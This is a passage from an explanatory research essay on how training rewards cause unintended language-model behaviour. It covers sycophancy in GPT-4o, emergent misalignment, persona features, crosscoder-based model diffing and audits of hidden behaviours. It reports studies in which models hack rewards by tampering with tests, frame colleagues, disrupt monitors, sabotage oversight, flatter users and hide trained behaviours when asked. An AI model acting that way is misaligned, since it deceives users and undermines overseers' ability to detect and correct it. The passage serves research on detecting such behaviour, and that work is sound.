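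For GPT-5.5 itself, OpenAI fell back on instructing Codex, its programming tool, not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction. Such an instruction can suppress the words where it applies, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

### Several changes at once in GPT-4o

OpenAI established less about the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. It first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum. Three days later it gave a broader explanation, tentatively blaming a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

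When rewards are added together, two changes to training can reinforce a behaviour that neither would reinforce alone. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one. One change adds 0.4 points to the flattering answer's score, and another adds 0.3. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.1 or 0.2 points. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training begins to reinforce flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

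OpenAI would have had difficulty detecting the sycophancy in its tests, because it had no deployment test for sycophancy and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

There is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the change, since the flattery became noticeable with the update and answers became more balanced when OpenAI restored the earlier version. The evidence about any single part of the update is much weaker, because OpenAI did not report retraining the model without that part. The company wrote that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory had a broad effect. In the goblin case, OpenAI at least compared how one reward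 scored answers with and without the habit.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Goblins and flattery resemble the behaviour that the rewards favoured, but in other experiments the behaviour that spreads looks quite different from the training task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including arguments for enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

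Betley and colleagues used SFT, but Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with a reward alone. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on programming tasks and on questions about health, law and car maintenance. A judge model rewarded incorrect answers in some runs and correct answers in others. They tested the resulting models on 44 prompts that might draw out malicious answers, such as a question about what the model would do if it ruled the world.

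Wang and colleagues found that models rewarded for bad answers became more misaligned as training went on. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, although safety training had made no clear difference in their supervised fine-tuning experiments with GPT-4o. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because it generates the answers it learns from. The models also became less coherent later in training, so the team measured each one at the last point where few of its answers were incoherent.

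Reward hacking is a more realistic danger than rewarding bad medical advice, which no developer sets out to do. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, such as by tampering with the tests that check its code. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack rewards in the company's production training environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. The researchers had taught the models about the hacks beforehand, either in the prompt or by training them on synthetic documents.

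Outsiders don't have Anthropic's training environments or Claude's weights. Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained the models on programming problems with three possible hacks. In one setup, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to hack under most settings of the KL penalty, but the misbehaviour that followed was inconsistent.

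In another setting, the models learned about the hacks only from synthetic documents, of which there were about 70,000. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack this way, but the Olmo models did in both runs at each size.

| Olmo run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
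| 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The rates are percentages of misaligned responses. In the first run, the test about framing a colleague accounts for more than four fifths of the 12.8% average, so the misbehaviour was narrower than that average might suggest.

Golechha and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled, which is close to the comparison that defines a reinforced behaviour. With the hacks enabled, the 32-billion-weight Olmo was significantly more misaligned than this baseline. The difference was less clear for the 7-billion-weight model, because its baseline had also become more misaligned. The synthetic documents alone had made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found in its own model. Without the baseline, researchers could easily have blamed reward hacking for all of the misbehaviour.

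Wang and colleagues got a different result when they trained a model to hack real programming tasks. The model scored zero on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more prone to sabotaging oversight. Reward hacking can evidently spread beyond the training task, but how far seems to depend on the model, the training and the test.

### Harmless training and the measurement of harm

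Even the reward hacking results involve training that reinforces something undesirable, but Jørgenvåg and colleagues reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning can amplify emergent misalignment from rewards that seem harmless. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) count this result among the evidence that emergent misalignment isn't specific to supervised fine-tuning. If Jørgenvåg and colleagues' result holds widely, a developer could not rule out broad misbehaviour by checking that a reward favours nothing harmful.

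Supervised fine-tuning on harmless data can lead a model to give misaligned answers. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones, then collected 150 answers to each of eight questions. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after the aesthetic data and 4.52% after the scatological data, compared with 4.01% in earlier work for a model trained on insecure code. These models were trained by imitation, so the rates don't show how often a harmless reward would have the same effect. Nearly a quarter of the answers after the aesthetic training were also incoherent, so some of the misalignment may reflect a general disruption of the model's behaviour.

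Most studies in this area rely on the same few questions, a judge model and fixed score thresholds. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models and thirteen training datasets on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, so a 5% rate in two models need not mean that the same behaviour has spread in both.

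### The explanation by shared persona features

A model trained to give bad advice about cars may also say it wants to rule the world. Wang and colleagues propose that this happens because pretraining on text by and about many kinds of character gives a model features for those characters. A feature for a malicious character makes bad advice more probable in every domain, so training on bad car advice can lower the loss by strengthening that feature. The model then becomes malicious in other conversations too.

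Training favours a feature that many examples share, because their updates to it add up. Suppose each of 6,000 bad answers pushes the network one unit along a direction they all share and one unit along a direction of its own. By the end, the network has moved 6,000 units along the shared direction and one unit along each of the others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports that the general solution achieved lower loss than a narrow one and was more robust to disturbance. A model can still learn the narrow solution if training adds a KL penalty.

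Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. They then steered the original model with each of 1,000 such features. The feature with the strongest effect was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on attempts to make a model play an uncensored role, so they named it the toxic persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other features with strong effects concerned sarcasm.

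The models' own reasoning also provides some evidence. After training on bad answers, o3-mini sometimes described itself in its visible reasoning as having another persona, such as a "bad boy".

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models. When they added the most effective one, from Gemma 3 27B, to a model trained on good advice, 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. The 62% was the best result of a search over many features and strengths, and most of the candidates they chose had no such effect. But the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. In three of the models, random features from the same pool produced misaligned answers an average of 0.2% of the time or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones.

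Steering shows that these features can cause misalignment, but not that training caused it through them. Vetter and colleagues found that the features whose activation rose most in training were no better at producing misalignment than other features. Some of the features that produced it best also could not be used to remove it from models trained on bad advice. Wang and colleagues found that steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single feature matched the behaviour of any of their fine-tuned models. Training may cause misalignment through a mixture of features, or the features may be only part of the mechanism.

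### Why the spread is uneven

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that after harmful training, models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were more similar to the training data. If training had simply switched the models to an evil character, the change should have appeared in all kinds of conversation. The researchers measured similarity using the original model's activations, before the harmful training. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the data and the harmfulness of the later answer averaged −0.73. They found no such trend when they instead prompted a model to be evil.

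The correlation is less impressive than it looks because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. In three of the four datasets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which may make a harmful answer easier to give. The insecure code result doesn't have that second weakness.

Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. In Olmo, the directions associated with misalignment were similar for medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

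These results are easier to reconcile with several features that are active to different degrees in different contexts than with a single evil persona that all harmful training strengthens. They are also consistent with the formula for $K_\theta$, in which an update has most effect on prompts whose gradients resemble those of the training prompts. However, distance between activations is only a rough substitute for $K_\theta$, and none of these studies measured both.

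An uneven spread also makes repairs hard to judge. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1% with 120 examples of correct code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similarly quick recovery in Qwen2.5-14B after 40 examples of good financial advice. The model then resisted further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the team matched their lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

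Other repairs may work only on the questions that researchers usually ask. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that three proposed interventions reduce or remove emergent misalignment on existing tests, but found that certain cues in a prompt can still bring the misbehaviour back. A developer who tests a repaired model only on general questions could therefore miss it.

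## Comparing the network before and after training

A developer who tests a model by asking it questions will find only the behaviours that those questions bring out. With model diffing, researchers try to find changes without knowing what to ask. They run the model from before and after a training stage on the same texts, compare the activations, and try to name what has changed. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare this to how programmers review the changes between two versions of a program instead of rereading all of it. They suggest that model diffing could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release. This is speculation, because outsiders don't have the weights needed to test it.

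### Average differences in activations

The simplest method is subtraction. If $h_t(x)$ stands for the activations at one layer for token $t$ of text $x$, the average difference over $N$ texts is

$$\bar\delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_t^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_t^{\text{before}}(x_i)\big)$$

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies this to 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers have given a known unusual property to test whether a method can find it. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned to give harmful advice or to hide a secret word in a guessing game. One had learned to express a love of cats from training on lists of numbers. The team computed the average difference on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to these topics, using only the first five tokens of each.

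The result is a direction, which the team translated into the tokens it makes more probable and also added to the trained model's activations while the model answered unrelated prompts. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the tokens included "Culinary", and when the direction was added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with baking instructions. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments". An agent running on GPT-5 then used this evidence to guess what each model had been taught. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it did more than twice as well at naming the general aim of the training and over 30 times better at naming specific details.

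An average of this kind reveals a shift that occurs in every text. If training moves the activations by one unit along a cake direction in every text, the average shift is one unit. But if training moves them by ten units along a flattery direction only when users show the model their own work, and this happens in one text in a thousand, the average shift is only 0.01 units. In the first five tokens of random web pages, that context may never occur. Opposite shifts in different contexts also cancel out. To find changes like these, researchers need a method that analyses different contexts separately.

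### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps contexts apart because different features are active on different texts. But training one SAE on the old model and another on the new one produces two unrelated dictionaries. One solution, described in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), is to train a single SAE on the differences $h^{\text{after}} - h^{\text{before}}$. The subtraction cancels whatever is identical in the two models. But because the SAE is not trained on the original activations, it can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become stronger.

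A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, works with both sets of activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare the pretrained Gemma 2 2B (the base model) with its chat version. An encoder reads the activations of both models for the same text and outputs one list of feature activations $f_j(x)$. Two decoders then use that list to reconstruct the activations of each model:

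$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Each feature $j$ has a direction $d_j^{\text{base}}$ in the base model and a direction $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the chat model, and the $b$ terms are constants. The original method trains the crosscoder to keep the reconstruction errors small while using few features. With squared errors, the loss for one text is

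$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\big\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\big\|^2 + \tfrac12\big\|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\big\|^2 + \mu\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

The last term is an L1 penalty on every active feature, proportional to its activation and the lengths of its two directions. A larger $\mu$ makes the description sparser.

If only the chat model uses a concept, the crosscoder has no use for a direction in the base model, and the length of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore classify features by comparing the two lengths:

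$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

$\Delta_j$ is 0.5 when a feature has the same length in both models. Minder and colleagues call a feature shared if $\Delta_j$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, base-only if it is below 0.1 and chat-only if it is above 0.9. A feature with length 1 in the chat model and 0.05 in the base model has $\Delta_j = 0.975$, so it is chat-only. Minder and colleagues found two ways in which a concept that the base model already had can be classed as chat-only, so the chat-only features can't simply be read as a list of what training added.

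### How an old concept can look new

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose both models represent the idea that the user has said something false, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and let $\mu$ be 0.4. If the true strength is $a$ and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount $s$, the loss is $\tfrac12(a-s)^2 + \mu s$, which is smallest at $s = a - \mu$, or at $s = 0$ if $a - \mu$ is negative. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs the concept with strength 0.6 in the chat model and zero in the base model. Omitting it from the base model gives a loss of 0.045, while reconstructing it fully would give 0.12. The feature's base direction then has length zero, so $\Delta_j = 1$ and the concept looks new, although training only made it about three times as strong.

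In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but with a different feature. Suppose a concept related to refusing requests is active in both models on 100 texts, and only in the chat model on 50 more. An accurate description would use a shared feature for the 100 texts and a chat-only feature for the other 50. But the crosscoder can also use a chat-only feature for all 150 texts and a separate base-only feature for the 100. If all activations and lengths are 1, the L1 penalty is the same for both descriptions:

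$$\mu\,(100\times 2 + 50) = \mu\,(150 + 100) = 250\mu$$

The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss is no lower for the accurate description. In the inaccurate description, two thirds of the chat-only feature's activity is on texts where the base model has the same concept.

Minder and colleagues propose a check called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly new feature and finds the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations:

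$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near zero means that the base model lacks the concept, and a ratio near one means that both models have it equally. To tell the two artefacts apart, Minder and colleagues also calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part that it missed. Complete shrinkage leaves the concept in the missed part, where the first example has a ratio of 0.3. Decoupling leaves it in the reconstructed part, where the second example has a ratio of 0.67. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as new only if the ratio is below 0.2 for the missed part and below 0.5 for the reconstructed part, so both features would fail. These limits are a matter of judgement,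 and a concept with a tenth of its final strength in the base model could still pass as new.

The proposed correction is to train the crosscoder with BatchTopK, a method from earlier work on SAEs. BatchTopK drops the L1 penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations across a batch of texts. This removes the pressure to shrink a useful direction to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because the inaccurate description in the second example needs 250 activations and the accurate one needs only 150.

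### What the correction recovers

On Gemma, the crosscoder with the L1 penalty produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the latent scaling check. With BatchTopK, most of the chat-only features passed the check. The L1 crosscoder also produced 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature with nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts, so not every pair is a pure duplicate.

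Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta_j$ and compared the upper half with the lower. Near the start of a response, adding the upper half reduced the divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the lower half. With the L1 crosscoder, features with a higher $\Delta_j$ reduced the divergence no more than the others did, but latent scaling could still identify the features that had a larger effect.

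Even the corrected dictionary misses much of what makes the chat model different. Adding all the features reduced the divergence by 78% near the start of a response, but by only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than adding the part it did reconstruct.

Many of the chat-only features from BatchTopK were easy to interpret. One responds to false statements by the user, one to questions about the model's own feelings, and several to different reasons for refusing a request. A feature for false statements could help researchers check whether a model that agrees with a mistaken user still represents the claim as false. About 40% of the chat-only features activate mostly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's. Minder and colleagues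 found that copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone brought the output at least as close to the chat model's as using the most chat-specific half of the features did.

Someone studying reinforcement also needs to know which existing features training strengthened, not only which features are new. Olmo 3, for example, already gave in to some mistaken users before DPO made it do so more often. If DPO had doubled the strength of an existing feature, its direction would be twice as long after training and $\Delta_j$ would be 0.75, well below the chat-only range. Minder and colleagues mostly did not explore features outside that range. They also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different contexts. The Gemma comparison covers everything that happened between pretraining and the finished chat model, so preference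 training may account for only some of the features.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes a finer classification that uses the two directions to identify features that training has strengthened, weakened or turned. It also cites earlier work in which DPO made toxic features harder to detect in early layers and shifted them to later ones. If researchers compare only one layer, as Minder and colleagues did with the middle layer, a feature that has moved in this way could appear to have disappeared.

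### Reserving room for differences

BatchTopK has its own bias towards concepts that the models share. Minder and colleagues give an example in which it selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. When they gave each model its own quota of active features, the crosscoder found more chat-only features, but decoupling also increased and the number of truly new features did not increase.

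Jiralerspong and Bricken instead divide the dictionary in advance. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, some features can reconstruct only the first model, some only the second, and the rest both. They tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The divided dictionary recovered more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder, particularly when the dictionary was small, but it usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where a missed feature may do more harm than a false alarm.

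They also used the method on models with different architectures, which most earlier comparisons had avoided. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism and several Qwen features for narratives favourable to the Chinese government. Steering with these features changed the models' answers in the expected way. In a second comparison, they found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

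A divided dictionary reserves some features for one model by forcing their directions in the other model to have length zero, so a zero length no longer shows that the other model lacks the concept. To test this separately, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature, steered both models and had a judge model rate how similar the effects were. Reserved features more often had effects that didn't carry over. But Llama and Qwen differ in both their pretraining data and their later training, so the comparison can't show that preference training produced any of these features.

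*Delta-Crosscoder* returns to models from before and after the same training. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that standard crosscoders overlook small changes because they contribute so little to the reconstruction error. If a model's activations have length 100 and training shifts them by 1, the shift accounts for only 0.01% of their squared length. The researchers add a loss that applies to the shift itself:

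$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(h^{\text{after}} - h^{\text{before}}) - (W^{\text{after}} - W^{\text{before}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

The matrices $W$ contain the decoder directions for the two models, and $z_\Delta$ contains the activations of the 80% of features not reserved for shared concepts. To make relevant differences more likely to appear, Kassem and colleagues have the original model answer 100,000 prompts and the trained model answer another 100,000, then run both models on all the answers.

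They tested the method on ten model organisms of the same four types as in the study of average differences. For each organism, they examined the three features with the most lopsided directions. The method succeeded if at least one of these features produced the trained behaviour under steering and was active on relevant texts. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms. The next best crosscoder, which designates some features as shared, succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. A judge model scored Delta-Crosscoder and average differences about equally on false facts and harmful advice. Both got full marks on the guessing game, and average differences did better on the love of cats.

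Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero, but they use "false positive" to mean an organism on which a method finds nothing, which is a miss. To check for differences that weren't real, they compared a model with an identical copy of itself. The ratios of the directions' lengths all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means no difference. This result is reassuring, but the test is not very demanding, because identical models have no differences to misread. A comparison with a model trained on unremarkable data would show how often the method finds something suspicious in a harmless change.

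The features don't always correspond to the training data either. After training on bad medical advice, the strongest feature often made the model suggest risky investments instead. The same feature directions could produce harmful answers in the original model. This suggests that training had made an existing tendency easier to trigger, much as the persona explanation of emergent misalignment predicts. A researcher who knew only the feature might have looked for the cause in the wrong data.

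### Why narrow training may be too easy a test

Model organisms are useful because researchers know what training taught the network, but the ones in these tests learned from unusually uniform data. For example, the documents used to teach false baking facts are all about baking. A network can lower its loss on such data by shifting its activations towards baking in every context, and an average difference detects this constant shift.

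*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* provides evidence that the shift in activations reflects overfitting. When the team removed the shift, the models did worse on their training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data largely eliminated the traces, though in some cases the models then learned the intended property less well. The team warns that narrowly trained models may be poor substitutes for models given broad chat training.

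That warning applies to preference training too. A habit learned from varied preference data, such as Olmo 3's caving, may leave no trace of its topic when the networks are compared on the first five tokens of a web page. It might appear only after a user objects, so the comparison texts would have to include objections. Broad training could still leave a constant trace if nearly all the chosen responses had the same style, as they might when one strong model writes them all. Success on ten narrowly trained model organisms doesn't show which case is more common. A better test would hide a known behaviour in the labels of a large and varied preference dataset and ask researchers to find it.

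### Following features through reinforcement learning

Comparing only the first and last versions of a model hides the order in which changes happened. In the study of reinforcement learning on mathematics described earlier, Du and colleagues trained one SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and its later checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They then froze the SAE and used it to describe every checkpoint, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. Because the dictionary never changes, feature 4974 means the same direction at every step. Its drift is the change in its average activation:

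$$\text{drift}_f = \bar a_f(\text{final}) - \bar a_f(\text{start})$$

They applied this to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 13 checkpoints from 600 steps of GRPO. Most of the change occurred in about ten of the 12,288 features and was larger in late layers than in early ones. The strengthened features mostly concerned formatting, such as paragraph breaks. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. Training with other reinforcement learning algorithms moved the main features in the same direction, but the overall patterns of drift were only moderately similar (average rank correlation 0.42).

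Du and colleagues tested whether the strengthened features could cause the improvement in scores by adding the features' directions to the starting model's activations at several strengths. Strict accuracy again counts only correct answers inside the required markers.

| | Strict accuracy | Accuracy regardless of format | Use of markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
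| Steering at strength 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Steering at strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Steering at strength 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Steering at strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At strength 10, steering matched the effect of training on strict accuracy, and random directions produced no similar peak. The rise in accuracy regardless of format could be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the starting model (20.3% to 36.1%) and the steered model (25.5% to 42.2%) overlap heavily. So the features mainly made the model present answers in a form that the grader could read. Strength 10 was the best of the four strengths in the table, so the result probably overstates the effect of steering a little. The abstract says that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from training, but in these figures steering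 gained 14.2 points, slightly more than the 12.5 from training.

As with the persona features, steering shows that stronger formatting features are enough to produce the new format, but not that training produced it through them. Removing features from a trained model tests whether it depends on them, and the two tests can give very different results. In a second experiment, Du and colleagues identified a group of features associated with arithmetic. Removing these from the trained model reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems, regardless of format, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. But activating the arithmetic features in the starting model recovered only 6 of the about 34 points gained from training. A researcher who used only steering might have concluded that these features hardly mattered.

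Other evidence suggests that training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. In a related mathematics model, Du and colleagues took 29 problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts.

The dictionary has large gaps here too. By the researchers' measure, it failed to account for about 52% of the variation in the starting model's activations and 54% in the final model's. They also trained it only on activations from the last token of each prompt, before the model had begun to answer, so it may represent some features of the written solutions poorly. The choice of texts also affects what a comparison can find. In one longer run, the model learned to reply to its training prompts with little more than the answer, and its average reply fell from 205 tokens to 9. It still wrote normal solutions to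 other mathematics problems, so a comparison that used only those problems could have missed this change.

These findings concern a reward for correct and readable answers to mathematics problems. A reward model trained on human preferences scores many qualities at once, and those it rewards most may be harder to recognise than a paragraph break. A developer who saved checkpoints during preference training could still use the same method to track features through them.

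### Audits with a known answer

Finding a feature is useful only if an investigator can work out from it what the model does. Audits test this by asking people or automated agents to find a behaviour that someone else has hidden in a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an audit of a model whose hidden objective was to exploit the biases of reward models. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered it, and the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Because these teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much studying the activations helped.

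*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single model with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers taught half of the models their behaviour through example conversations and the other half through synthetic documents describing it. They also trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation.

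| Tools available to the agent | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuation of raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and generation of user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced openings to answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

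The three best tools all make the model write something other than a normal reply, using many varied prompts from a helper model. Without the helper, these tools did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

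Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could find accurate clues without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, sometimes it couldn't separate the clues from noise, and sometimes it saw the right evidence but failed to turn it into a hypothesis. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger investigator might do better with the same evidence.

None of the tools compared a model with its version from before training, so the weak results for SAEs are not evidence against model diffing. An SAE applied to one model lists everything the model represents, most of it unrelated to the hidden behaviour, while a comparison can at least exclude what was there before training. The agent with access to average differences did far better than agents that could only chat, but it was tested on narrow model organisms, and AuditBench suggests that success depends heavily on how a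 model learned its behaviour. For instance, having models continue raw text revealed more than 80% of the behaviours they had learned from documents, but the method's advantage largely disappeared on the hardest models trained on conversations.

Which tool worked best also depended on the behaviour. The agent reliably found flattery through ordinary chat, because the models flattered users in everyday answers. Deference to users was harder to find. The agent identified it in only 17 of 64 investigations with chat alone, but in 41 with summaries of automated test conversations, which often ran over several turns. However, those summaries lowered the overall success rate.

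### From a difference to the reward behind it

Laboratories have begun to use model diffing on their own commercial models. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic did so in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the capabilities and safety report released with the model. The company tracked how behaviours linked to evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, emerged during training. Such a comparison can show roughly when a change took place. If a developer had introduced a new reward at that point, the timing would be some evidence that the reward caused the change. The timing would help much less in a case like the GPT-4o update, where several changes to training arrived together.

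Even a complete and accurate description of what changed in the network would leave the reward uncertain. In the earlier example, a small bonus for creature words led to the same overall rate of creature words as a weaker KL penalty with no bonus. A feature for creatures would become more active in both cases, and steering with it would produce goblins in both. To use the features to distinguish the two cases, a researcher would have to compare how active the creature feature was within playful answers. That requires the same guess about what to hold fixed as comparing the answers themselves.

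A better approach is to compare two trained models that differ only in the suspected training signal. Blank and colleagues created two such models when they retrained Olmo 3 with the labels swapped. Both models trained on the same text, so a crosscoder applied to both could separate the effect of the labels from that of the text much better than a comparison with the SFT model could. It would still show only the combined effect of all the labels on the network, not which preference pairs were responsible.

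## Tracing a behaviour to preference examples

Retraining Olmo 3 with its labels swapped measured the combined effect of all the labels. To measure the effect of each preference pair, a developer would have to retrain the model once for every pair, leaving that pair out, and see how the behaviour changed. Training-data attribution is an attempt to estimate the results of those runs without doing them all.

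Let $\phi(\theta)$ measure a behaviour in a model with weights $\theta$, such as how often it gives in to a mistaken user, and let $\theta(D)$ be the weights after training on dataset $D$. The contribution of example $z$ is then

$$\phi\big(\theta(D)\big) - \phi\big(\theta(D \setminus \{z\})\big)$$

*Concept-TRAK* (2025), which applies attribution to image generators, describes this leave-one-out retraining as exact but impractical for large models. The preference dataset for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, has 378,341 pairs, so testing every pair this way would take that many extra training runs.

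The test would have two problems even with unlimited computing power. Two runs on the same data differ because of their random seeds, and that difference could easily outweigh the effect of one pair. Pairs can also be redundant. If either of two nearly identical pairs is enough to teach a habit, removing one changes nothing, so both have a measured contribution of zero, although removing both would eliminate the habit. In practice, researchers rank the examples with an estimate that takes little computing power, remove thousands of the highest-ranked ones, and retrain once to see whether the behaviour declines.

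### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of retraining from the gradients of a single trained model. Imagine counting example $z$ slightly more, by adding $\epsilon$ times its own loss to the average training loss. If the original weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss, the new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$ lies approximately where

$$H(\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta) + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta) = 0$$

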